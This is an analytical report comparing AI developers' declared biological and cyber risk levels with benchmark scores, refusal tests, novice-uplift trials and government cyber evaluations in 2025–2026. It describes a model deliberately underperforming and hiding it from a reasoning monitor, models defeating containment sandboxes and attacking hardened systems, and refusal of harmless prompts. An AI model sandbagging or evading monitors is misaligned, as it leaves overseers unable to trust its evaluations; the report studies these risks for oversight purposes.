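This affects models with high levels most, because those levels bring safeguards that cause refusals. At least some of Opus 4's refusals are what one would expect from the ASL-3 classifiers. Outsiders therefore have the most trouble checking whether these models are as capable as their levels suggest, unless the developer gives them a version without the safeguards.

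### Higher scores under the same level in 2026

SecureBio now publishes model scores on a dashboard covering nine companies and more than three years. SecureBio says it runs every model with the same configuration, which removes one source of error, and combines the results into a single index of biological capability. Its main finding is that scores have kept rising since the best models outscored the experts.

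In April 2026, SecureBio ran pre-release tests on a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the next flagship, which OpenAI released to a limited group of organizations in June.

| Test | GPT-5 (High) | GPT-5.5, pre-release | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, full | 41.4% | 52.0% | about 54% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities | 48.0% | 56.2% | about 60% |
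| World Class Biology | 47.6% | 53.2% | 68% |

OpenAI treats both GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but the newer model scored 12 to 20 points higher. Test settings may have changed a little over the year, but hardly enough to explain that gain. From o3 to GPT-5, where the level did change, scores on the same tests changed by between −1.2 and +3.5 points. High has therefore covered a wide range of ability, so readers cannot assume that two OpenAI models are similar because both are High.

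OpenAI has also become more confident in the High designation, at least for one model. It gave GPT-5 that label as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in biology, OpenAI wrote that the biological tests "met our threshold for High capability" and fell below Critical.

Some of the gaps between developers in 2026 are clear. On World Class Biology, the pre-release GPT-5.5 scored below some other OpenAI models but above every model SecureBio had tested from other companies. OpenAI has thus kept the lead in rare knowledge that it had over Grok 4 in 2025. On the full VCT, GPT-5.5 had the highest score so far, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already become the first model to beat every expert who took the test. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%, which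 would put it between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On SecureBio's practical tasks, GPT-5.5 did well but set no records.

Refusals also make the order of OpenAI's own models less certain. On World Class Biology, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on the questions it answered but refused about 16% of them. If refusals count as wrong answers, its score falls to about 48%. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% and refused only about 5%, so it ranks below GPT-5.4 if refusals are excluded and above it if they count as wrong. GPT-5.5 was also tested with its content filters off. The version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested in April seems to have been weaker than later ones, because SecureBio later put GPT-5.6 Sol's 68% about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a GPT-5.5 score near 59%.

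The improvements of 2026 would not necessarily matter in an attack. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for the research organization RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many test questions no longer distinguish new models from old ones. But the recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, are relevant to real-world risks, so they should not be dismissed as better test-taking. SecureBio's specialists found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts "meaningful" uplift on dual-use tasks, although it lacked judgment and still needed human input.

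### Refusals and models anyone can download

A model's declared level might still indicate how strictly it refuses dangerous requests, even if it reveals little about the model's knowledge. SecureBio's BioTIER test measures how strictly models refuse such requests, using 542 prompts written by 15 specialists. A public model should refuse 398 of them and answer the other 144, which are harmless. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports results for 52 models. Refusal rates on the dangerous prompts ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, while nearly every model answered almost all the harmless ones.

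GPT-5.6 Sol has a declared risk level of High and some of the best biology scores on record, but it refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the strictest models on this test refuse over 90%. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to trusted organizations, which may partly explain its looser filters.

Refusal rates also change while a model's declared risk level stays the same. During three months of testing, the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30% after Google added refusals to the API. SecureBio saw GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 become less strict over the same period, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. Filter changes are enough to explain these shifts, so the shifts aren't evidence that any of the models became more or less capable.

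Refusing more isn't always safer either. *RefusalBench*, which compares 18 models on biological research prompts, uses Youden's J, which here is roughly the share of dangerous prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Refusals on Anthropic's models depended mostly on the company's API, and nearly all carried the same standard reason code, which fits a filter outside the model better than case-by-case reasoning by the model.

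xAI, the company without capability levels, also has a good result on a harder kind of refusal test. The research company LatchBio hid hazards inside 46 tasks that look like ordinary research. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of these and completed 64.8% of the routine tasks, and that no other model exceeded 50% on both. xAI has an obvious interest in publicizing this, but LatchBio ran the tests. The result is a good reason not to read a missing level as a sign of weak safeguards.

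Anyone can download and run open-weight models, and users can remove the developer's safeguards. Many of these models have no declared level. On BioTIER, even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts. SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight models in capability.

That figure describes general capability, so it is only a rough guide to how an open-weight model would do on the VCT. If it holds for virology, models about as good as GPT-5 became freely available around the end of 2025 without a High designation, and a determined user could remove any filters they had. Someone choosing a model to misuse would then be better off with one of these than with a model labeled High, even if it scored slightly lower.

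### A laboratory trial with novices

Written tests cannot show whether any of these models had crossed a threshold, because the thresholds concern what people can do with a model's help. A randomized trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al.), comes closer. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from genetic material. One group could use mid-2025 language models, and the other had only the internet.

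In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. These percentages fit 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, a difference of one person. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the models could have made completion much less likely or almost three times as likely.

Progress on the individual tasks is more informative because more people succeeded at those. Across the tasks, the uplift estimated with a statistical model is about 1.4 times, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models probably gave a modest benefit, but the trial cannot rule out that they gave none. Some participants lost time to wrong answers from the AI models or lacked the skill to use the correct ones.

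*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as novices without them on questions and computer-based tasks. Most of that advantage disappeared in the laboratory. This contrast is the best evidence so far that a high VCT score does not translate directly into practical help for beginners.

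For novices, the models of mid-2025 probably had not crossed the thresholds, if crossing requires a several-fold increase in success. The whole interval for uplift on individual tasks is below 2.8, Anthropic's limit for acceptable real-world uplift. But that limit applies to the entire route to a weapon, and small gains can multiply along it. If an attacker has to succeed at three tasks in a row, an uplift of 1.4 on each becomes 2.7 overall. OpenAI's wording, "meaningful counterfactual assistance", doesn't include a number, so someone could argue that even an uplift of 1.4 is meaningful.

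The trial also compared people with models to people without them, so it cannot show whether GPT-5 helped novices more or less than o3 did. It therefore does not support the difference in their levels.

None of this makes the precautions of 2025 a mistake, because the developers had to make their decisions from May to August, under uncertainty and months before anyone could read the results. In the earlier cost example, a developer put the chance that its model had crossed the threshold at 10% and would go without safeguards only if that chance was below 5%. Suppose that results like those of Hong and colleagues are three times as likely if the model is below the threshold as if it is above. The odds that it is above then fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 27, a probability of about 3.6%. That developer could reasonably remove the safeguards after reading the trial, though it was right to apply them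 before. A developer that started at 20% would end up at about 8% and should keep them.

The trial left out people who already have laboratory experience, for whom the specialists who tested ChatGPT agent saw the most benefit. It also can't rule out risk from the models that developers release now. A model that scores 54% on the VCT may help a novice no more than one that scores 42% if the novice's main gap is practical skill, or it may make fewer of the errors that slowed participants in 2025. Finding out would require another laboratory trial with current models.

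## Cyber levels in 2026 compared with common tests

In biology, OpenAI's level rose in 2025 while scores on common tests hardly moved. In cybersecurity in 2026, the gains were large, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured some of them by giving models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same simulated attack on a company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did best, although Anthropic had no cyber level to declare for it. OpenAI declared High for one model in February as a precaution, and Critical for another in September based on a finding that the model had crossed the threshold.

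### How OpenAI went from High to Critical

OpenAI's cyber thresholds mostly concern zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw. A model is High if it can develop zero-day exploits that work remotely against well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

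- It can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels, without human intervention, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A hardened system is one with extra protections against attack.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI had been expecting its models to reach High for some time before it declared that one had. In November 2025, it rated its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". It then said that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* describes the next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, as "very capable" in cybersecurity but still below High.

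GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. This was a precaution, as OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. Fortune (2026) quotes a less careful post by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". People who read only the post could think OpenAI had confirmed that the model reached the threshold.

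This designation closely resembles the biological designations of 2025. OpenAI had forecast the crossing and prepared for it, then stopped requiring proof that it had happened. The level is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was much better than the model before it. The general trend suggests a moderate improvement over those months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports AISI's February estimate that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, tasks would have become about one and a half times as long between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex.

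OpenAI reached the Critical designation more gradually. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra may meet the threshold. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI made the designation in *Path to Astra* (2026), writing, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold".

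In February, "cannot rule out" was enough for OpenAI to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High, but in August it was not enough to designate Astra as Critical. That designation came 25 days later, after more evidence. OpenAI still took precautions in August that the declared level didn't reflect. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, including in training.

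OpenAI announced the finding together with its conclusion that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, so the date of the designation also doesn't show when the evidence became convincing.

### The evidence that Astra is Critical

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had assessed as High. Some of the tests are public or OpenAI's own. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench.

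| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, best of four attempts | work out how programs function without their source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | defeat software of the kind OpenAI uses internally to contain programs | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
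| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | complete long attack scenarios | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

These gaps are much larger than those between o3 and GPT-5 in biology. On FrontierCyber, Astra solved 38% of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15%. If we treat the 226 challenges as a random sample, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 15 to 31 percentage points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

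Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into exploits, but OpenAI warns that some of the answers may have been in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different published one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and it also found two zero-days while doing the tasks.

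None of these tests closely matches the definition of Critical, so the most important evidence comes from trials on real, widely used products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, and then supervised only to ensure safety and check results. They could not offer ideas or steer the research.

Astra produced a working attack on a browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, using flaws it had found itself.

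This makes the Critical rating a finding, unlike the High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex. But the definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes success on one browser and one operating system. Irregular used Astra to find zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also failed all seven challenges in Elite, FrontierCyber's hardest category. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that most medium and hard challenges also remained unsolved.

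The two sets of results may be compatible. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 simultaneous helper agents, whereas Irregular tested without public internet access. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened". Still, a strict reader of the definition could accept every published result and doubt that Astra had reached "many" such systems. OpenAI's evidence directly shows the ability on two targets. Concluding that it extends to many is a judgment, though a reasonable one given how much the scores rose.

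The same system card's summary says that Astra "reaches" both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. But according to the biology section, OpenAI treats the model as High "precautionarily", because it was above the company's indicative thresholds on three of four tests. On one of those three, the tacit knowledge test, Astra scored 63% against a threshold of 80%. It passed only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%. Counting refusals this way is a sensible way to get an upper bound, but it provides a different kind of evidence from a working exploit.

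Another test gives a further reason to treat these conclusions differently. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this covertly, the company would "likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions, so the test isn't evidence that it would do this on its own. But the possibility weakens any claim that the model is below a threshold, such as OpenAI's finding that it is not Critical in biology. It doesn't weaken the cyber finding, because a model can't fake a working exploit that experts have checked.

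### Anthropic without a cyber level, Google DeepMind with two cut-offs

Anthropic's policy had no capability threshold for cyberattacks when the company announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so no test result could have led to a cyber level. The same was true of later Claude models. The lack of a cyber level therefore doesn't show that Anthropic considered these models safe.

Anthropic still kept Mythos Preview off general release and offered it to selected organizations for defensive security work, through a program called Project Glasswing. Five months later, OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but limit its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, then extend them to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. Both companies decided to give defenders some cyber abilities first, but only OpenAI's decision came with a declared level.

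What an ordinary user can infer from a Critical label also depends on access. OpenAI notes that its published exploit scores for Astra reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the default product. In tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Someone with bad intentions and an ordinary account could plausibly get less help from Astra, which is rated Critical, than from Sol, which is rated High.

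Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cyber in 2025. The company reports that more recent Gemini models have also reached it, but not the critical capability level (CCL). The evidence behind these results could be similar to the evidence behind OpenAI's High for GPT-5.3-Codex, even though Google DeepMind's result sounds more reassuring. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a developer that sees worrying scores but no proof of the dangerous ability can report that a model reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. OpenAI declared High in February when it faced the same uncertainty.

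### AISI's simulated network attack

AISI built its simulation, "The Last Ones", because most cyber tests cover one skill at a time. The model starts with access to a simulated company network and has to complete 32 steps to take control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. In April, it completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, which puts it ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex and the newer GPT-5.4, both also in the comparison. The comparison named nine models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI.

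In May, AISI reported results for a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved after more training). It finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a 7-step simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI points out that later versions of the same model can change estimates of what leading models can do. A level attached to a model's name would not show such a change unless the developer tested again.

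Ten attempts per model are too few to rank models of similar ability. For 3 successes in 10, a 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, and for 6 in 10, from 26% to 88%. If the later Mythos checkpoint and GPT-5.5 were equally good and succeeded in 9 of their 20 combined attempts, the Mythos checkpoint would have six or more of those successes about 18% of the time. Its success on Cooling Tower makes a real lead more likely, but the size of any lead is unclear.

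The improvement over earlier models is much clearer, because none of them had finished at all. Other tests also support it. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, where a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete such tasks before April 2025. On a separate set of narrower tasks, the length of task that models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend by a wide margin. AISI doesn't know yet whether this is a one-off jump or a faster trend. It also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, using results from METR, a research non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete.

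These narrower tasks are already too easy to separate the best models. Six of them take an expert eight hours or more. Even with AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Without that limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time.

The network simulation used up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI expects that recent models would do better with more. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two simulations, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Their performance rose by about the same amount each time the computing budget was multiplied by a given factor, with no sign of levelling off. Testers with different budgets can therefore get different results for the same model.

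A more important limitation is that the simulated network has no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but can't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. OpenAI's High threshold concerns well-defended systems and stealthy intrusions, and its Critical threshold concerns hardened targets. A model could finish all 32 steps every time without meeting either threshold. The simulation is good for comparing models, but it can't show which of them had crossed OpenAI's thresholds.

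### Whether the levels put the models in the right order

| Model | Declared cyber level | Result on the 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | High, as a precaution | below Opus 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none available | 16 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | none available | finished 3 of 10, 22 steps on average |
| GPT-5.5 | High | finished 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | none available | finished 6 of 10 |

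Treating a missing cyber level as a sign of low capability would rank the two companies' models in the wrong order. GPT-5.3-Codex has a level and Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview don't, but both did better than GPT-5.3-Codex in AISI's tests. Opus 4.6's lead may be small, since AISI ran GPT-5.3-Codex only five times at the full budget, but Mythos Preview's lead is hard to dismiss.

The High level also covers a wide range of capability in cyber, as it does in biology. GPT-5.3-Codex never finished the simulated attack, while GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten attempts. OpenAI assessed both as High rather than Critical, along with its other models before Astra, up to and including GPT-5.6 Sol.

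OpenAI's levels put its own models in the right order, but any scale that only goes up will do that as long as each new model is better than the last, wherever the company places the steps between levels. The move to Critical is more informative because it coincided with a large measured gain. The published evidence doesn't show a similar gain for the move to High.

For models that anyone can download, AISI's common tests are more useful than developers' levels. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2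 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and that its safeguards did not block offensive cyber work. If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, abilities that put a closed model at High will be available without restrictions about half a year later.

Astra is harder to place among the newest models. The cyber results in its system card compare it with GPT-5.6 Sol, not with current Claude or Gemini models. AISI also tested Astra, but the results OpenAI includes in the system card concern abilities that could help the model evade monitoring, so they don't show how its cyber abilities compare with competitors'. Astra may well be the most capable model in cybersecurity, but its Critical label isn't evidence of that, because Anthropic has no such label and Google DeepMind uses a different threshold.

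## What a designation costs and earns a developer

The developer that decides a model's risk level also pays for the safeguards that level requires and receives any credit or attention from the announcement. These incentives can change the level even when the model's abilities stay the same. The 2025 designations best fit the explanation that developers declared a higher level once their safeguards were ready and declaring it brought little added burden. There is less support for the idea that they mainly wanted publicity, though some of them certainly got it.

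### What a higher level costs

A higher level can cost a developer in several ways:

- Computing power and blocked questions: when it activated ASL-3, Anthropic expected its classifiers to add "only moderate compute overhead" and warned that they might still block some legitimate questions. It gave no figures for either.
- Stricter security: under ASL-3, two people have to authorize access to the model's weights, and staff computers run only approved software. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI, note that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections took.
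- Restricted access: OpenAI put the advanced cyber abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex behind a trusted access program, according to Fortune.
- Delayed release: if the safeguards aren't finished, the product has to wait. Claude was bringing in over $2 billion a year when Anthropic was preparing ASL-3, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Perrigo at the time, "We really don't want to impact customers".

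Developers can limit some of these drawbacks by choosing what to block. Kaplan said that Anthropic wasn't trying to stop every misuse involving biological weapons, and that the exceptions included some that could kill people but probably wouldn't cause a pandemic. A wider filter would have made Claude less useful than its rivals to people with legitimate questions.

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had implemented ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but doubted that this would be true of higher levels. As an example, it cited RAND's security standard for stopping the most capable state attackers, which RAND considers "currently not possible" to meet. Declaring ASL-3 was therefore manageable, but declaring a much higher level under the old policy could have stopped the company from releasing models at all.

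### What it earns

Anthropic emphasizes that it gained practice with its protections, and some of this work was useful beyond ASL-3. For example, to limit how fast data could leave its secure systems, Anthropic had to work out how data was moving through them, which also made it better at detecting intrusions.

A developer can also gain a reputation for care. Writing for the security non-profit NTI, Teran praised OpenAI in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* for treating the agent as High "even without definitive evidence of risk". She listed this among the practices other developers should copy, though she added that the real test would be how well the safeguards worked.

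A designation may also protect a company from blame. If someone misuses a model, its developer can point out that it recognized the danger and followed its own procedure. OpenAI used this kind of defense when a watchdog accused it of breaking California law with GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the model had "completed our full testing and governance process". But the accusation arose because OpenAI had declared the model High, so a designation can also attract blame.

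Finally, a high risk level draws attention to how powerful a model is. When Anthropic launched Opus 4, Kaplan told Perrigo that someone could try to make "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu", and that Anthropic's modeling suggested this might be possible. His claim was much more striking than the results of Anthropic's planning trial, where every plan contained critical failures. Sam Altman's post about GPT-5.3-Codex also sounded more certain than OpenAI's documents.

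Anthropic wanted some of the attention that a designation brings. It said it had hoped to use evidence that a model had reached a threshold to persuade governments and other companies to act. By February 2026, it had concluded that this mostly hadn't worked, because its own uncertainty about the thresholds made for "a weak external case". A precautionary designation is enough to justify a company's own safeguards, but it gives other companies little reason to adopt theirs.

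### How costs and gains move the cut-off

The earlier cost formula compared F, the cost of needless safeguards, with M, the cost of leaving a dangerous model without them. It can also include D, the cost of holding a model back until its safeguards are ready, and R, the reputation and other side benefits of declaring. The developer pays D and gains R whether or not the model is dangerous. Its expected loss from declaring is then (1 − p) × F + D − R, and declaring is the cheaper choice when

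p > (F + D − R) / (F + M).

With M at 20F, as before, the cut-off moves a long way:

| Situation | D | R | Cut-off for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards ready, no side benefits | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Safeguards unfinished, waiting is costly | 4F | 0 | 24% |
| Safeguards ready, some gain in reputation | 0 | F/2 | 2% |
| Safeguards ready, large gain in reputation | 0 | F | 0% |

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has crossed the threshold. It would wait to declare the level until its safeguards are ready, even though the test results are the same before and after. A developer could do this in good faith, because delay does real harm. If the gain in reputation is as large as F, the developer would declare the level whatever the tests show.

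### Two opposite suspicions

Ho and Berg write that one could argue that AI companies "have an incentive to underreport or insufficiently test biorisk capabilities", because doing so spares them the friction of safeguards. They don't accuse any company of this, but they suggest that tests by outside organizations may deserve more trust.

Anthropic has acknowledged a similar problem in its own policy. According to Williams and Freund, the company justified replacing that policy in 2026 partly by saying it had created perverse incentives. Crossing a higher threshold could have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had crossed one.

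Others suspect that developers declare high levels to advertise their models or their own sense of responsibility. One online commenter on the ASL-3 announcement thought such policies were public relations for both, and expected companies to rewrite their tests or policies whenever the safeguards got in the way of a release. Both suspicions could be true, since a company could advertise a level that places little burden on it and still avoid a more burdensome one.

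Kaplan says Anthropic's policy gives it an economic reason to finish the safeguards on time, because it loses customers if it can't release a model. This plausibly explains why Anthropic built the safeguards early. It doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if Opus 4 had been ready before the safeguards, which is when Ho and Berg's incentive would be strongest.

### What each explanation predicts

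If capability determines the declared level, it should rise when a model does clearly better on tests. If the readiness of safeguards determines it, it should rise when they are finished, even if test scores are flat. A developer that wants to avoid friction would be expected to read borderline results leniently while safeguards are expensive. One that wants publicity would be expected to give its flagship models high levels early and express more certainty than its evidence supports.

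| Explanation | Cases that fit | Cases that fit badly |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5 |
| Readiness | Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 | the restrictions on Astra in August 2026 |
| Avoiding friction | o3, Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Publicity | Altman's post on GPT-5.3-Codex | o3, GPT-5.6 Luna |

GPT-5 is the best test of whether a developer's readiness affects the risk level it declares, because the model scored about the same as o3 and OpenAI already had monitoring it could reuse. OpenAI also gave "organizational readiness" as its main reason for the designation. Anthropic's decision to protect its next top model pre-emptively also suggests that readiness affects the declared level.

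Publicity may well explain how executives talk about designations, but it doesn't explain their timing well. OpenAI didn't declare the level when it released o3, although o3 was a flagship with leading virology scores and a company looking for attention could easily have done so. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.6 Luna the same level as the GPT-5.6 flagship, even though designating a second model brings little extra attention.

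OpenAI would have declared a low level for o3 if it wanted to avoid friction or was waiting until its safeguards were ready. The published scores don't show whether it believed that level was correct. If it thought o3 was below High, it simply became more cautious by July. If it suspected that o3 had crossed the threshold but didn't have safeguards ready, it under-declared.

### Why the motives are hard to separate

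Companies build safeguards because they expect their models to become more capable, and they plan to finish the safeguards around when they expect a model to cross a threshold. If the forecast is roughly right, better models and working safeguards arrive within the same few months. A rise in the declared level at that point could reflect capability or company policy.

If a company has promised not to release a High model without safeguards and the safeguards aren't ready, it has to delay the model or conclude that the model is below the High threshold. The public may not hear about a delay, and a below-threshold rating looks like an ordinary finding of low capability. As a result, nearly every model released with a high level also has finished safeguards, whatever the company's motive was.

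Dated records would help most, because they would show outsiders whether executives chose the level once the test results came in or only once the safeguards had passed their own tests. Applying each new standard to older models would also help. If OpenAI had raised o3's level in July 2025, a change in its standard would have been easy to see.

A developer could also lower a level after reassuring evidence, which would show that evidence can move levels in both directions. But such evidence tends to come too late. Anthropic found that more powerful models are available by the time laboratory trials finish, and Hong and colleagues' trial had the same problem.

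### Astra as a costly declaration

A statement about risk is more believable when the speaker gives something up by making it. By that standard, the restrictions that OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, before it had found Astra to be Critical, were a stronger signal than its earlier precautionary designations. OpenAI delayed its own work on Astra because some of its protections were not yet good enough, while for GPT-5 it had only reused existing safeguards.

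This suggests that OpenAI took the possibility seriously. It also counts against a simple version of the readiness explanation, in which a company acknowledges a danger only once it can handle it. But OpenAI made the formal designation only once it considered the safeguards good enough for release.

It is hard to tell how much the restrictions hurt OpenAI. Work that met the new requirements could continue, and OpenAI cleared Astra for release within a month. The warning was also good publicity for a model that OpenAI was about to sell, partly to people who defend computer networks. Limiting the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers may have hurt OpenAI more, since it kept part of the product from most customers after release.

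OpenAI's pause is evidence only of what the company believed. The evidence that Astra could attack hardened systems comes from the exploits that experts checked, and it would be just as strong if OpenAI had paused nothing.

Astra also went through a federal review that outsiders can't assess. A June 2026 executive order asks developers to give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The review is voluntary, the White House has kept its standards confidential, and nobody has to publish the results. Such a review could one day confirm a developer's declared level, but so far the public has nothing from it to compare with OpenAI's own account.

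### How Anthropic changed ASL-3 before declaring it

Developers can also change how demanding a level is by rewriting its requirements. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. ASL-3 had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", people inside the company working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this "a minor revision" to a footnote.

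Critics objected that Anthropic had weakened its security standard at the last minute so that it could meet the standard. The exclusion seems to cover employees with some access to the systems that process model weights, and outsiders don't know how many such employees there are. Hackers often get into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a company that is poorly protected against its own staff probably can't be well protected against organized criminals.

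Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could no longer rule out that a model needed it. If Anthropic met only the new standard, it may have been breaking its own policy in the days before the change. It may instead have met the old standard with temporary measures, or reached its conclusion about Opus 4 only after 14 May, and nobody outside the company could check whether it had complied.

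Anthropic responds that theft by insiders matters little to the dangers ASL-3 addresses. The biological threat it has in mind involves many people using an unprotected model, which it argues is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It adds that few employees could steal a model. For the automated research threshold, it was worried about sabotage by an AI system inside the company, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

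The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable but incomplete. Someone could steal a model for commercial reasons and then pass it on, and once copies spread, many people would have an unprotected model. The argument also doesn't explain the timing, because it was just as true months earlier. An innocent explanation is that companies examine a standard most closely when they are about to apply it. Even so, a rule that a company can relax the week before it takes effect is a weak constraint.

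Six weeks before that change, Anthropic had removed another possible obstacle. It dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Under that commitment, it would have needed tests for ASL-4 before it had an ASL-3 model. Anthropic said the commitment added unnecessary complexity because thresholds don't naturally come in discrete levels.

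Both changes made ASL-3 easier to declare. In the formula, a lower F or D lowers the cut-off, so a less demanding standard could lead a company to protect more models but give each one less protection. A reader who sees "ASL-3" on a model from late May 2025 therefore needs to know which version of the standard applied.

### Dropping the pledge to pause

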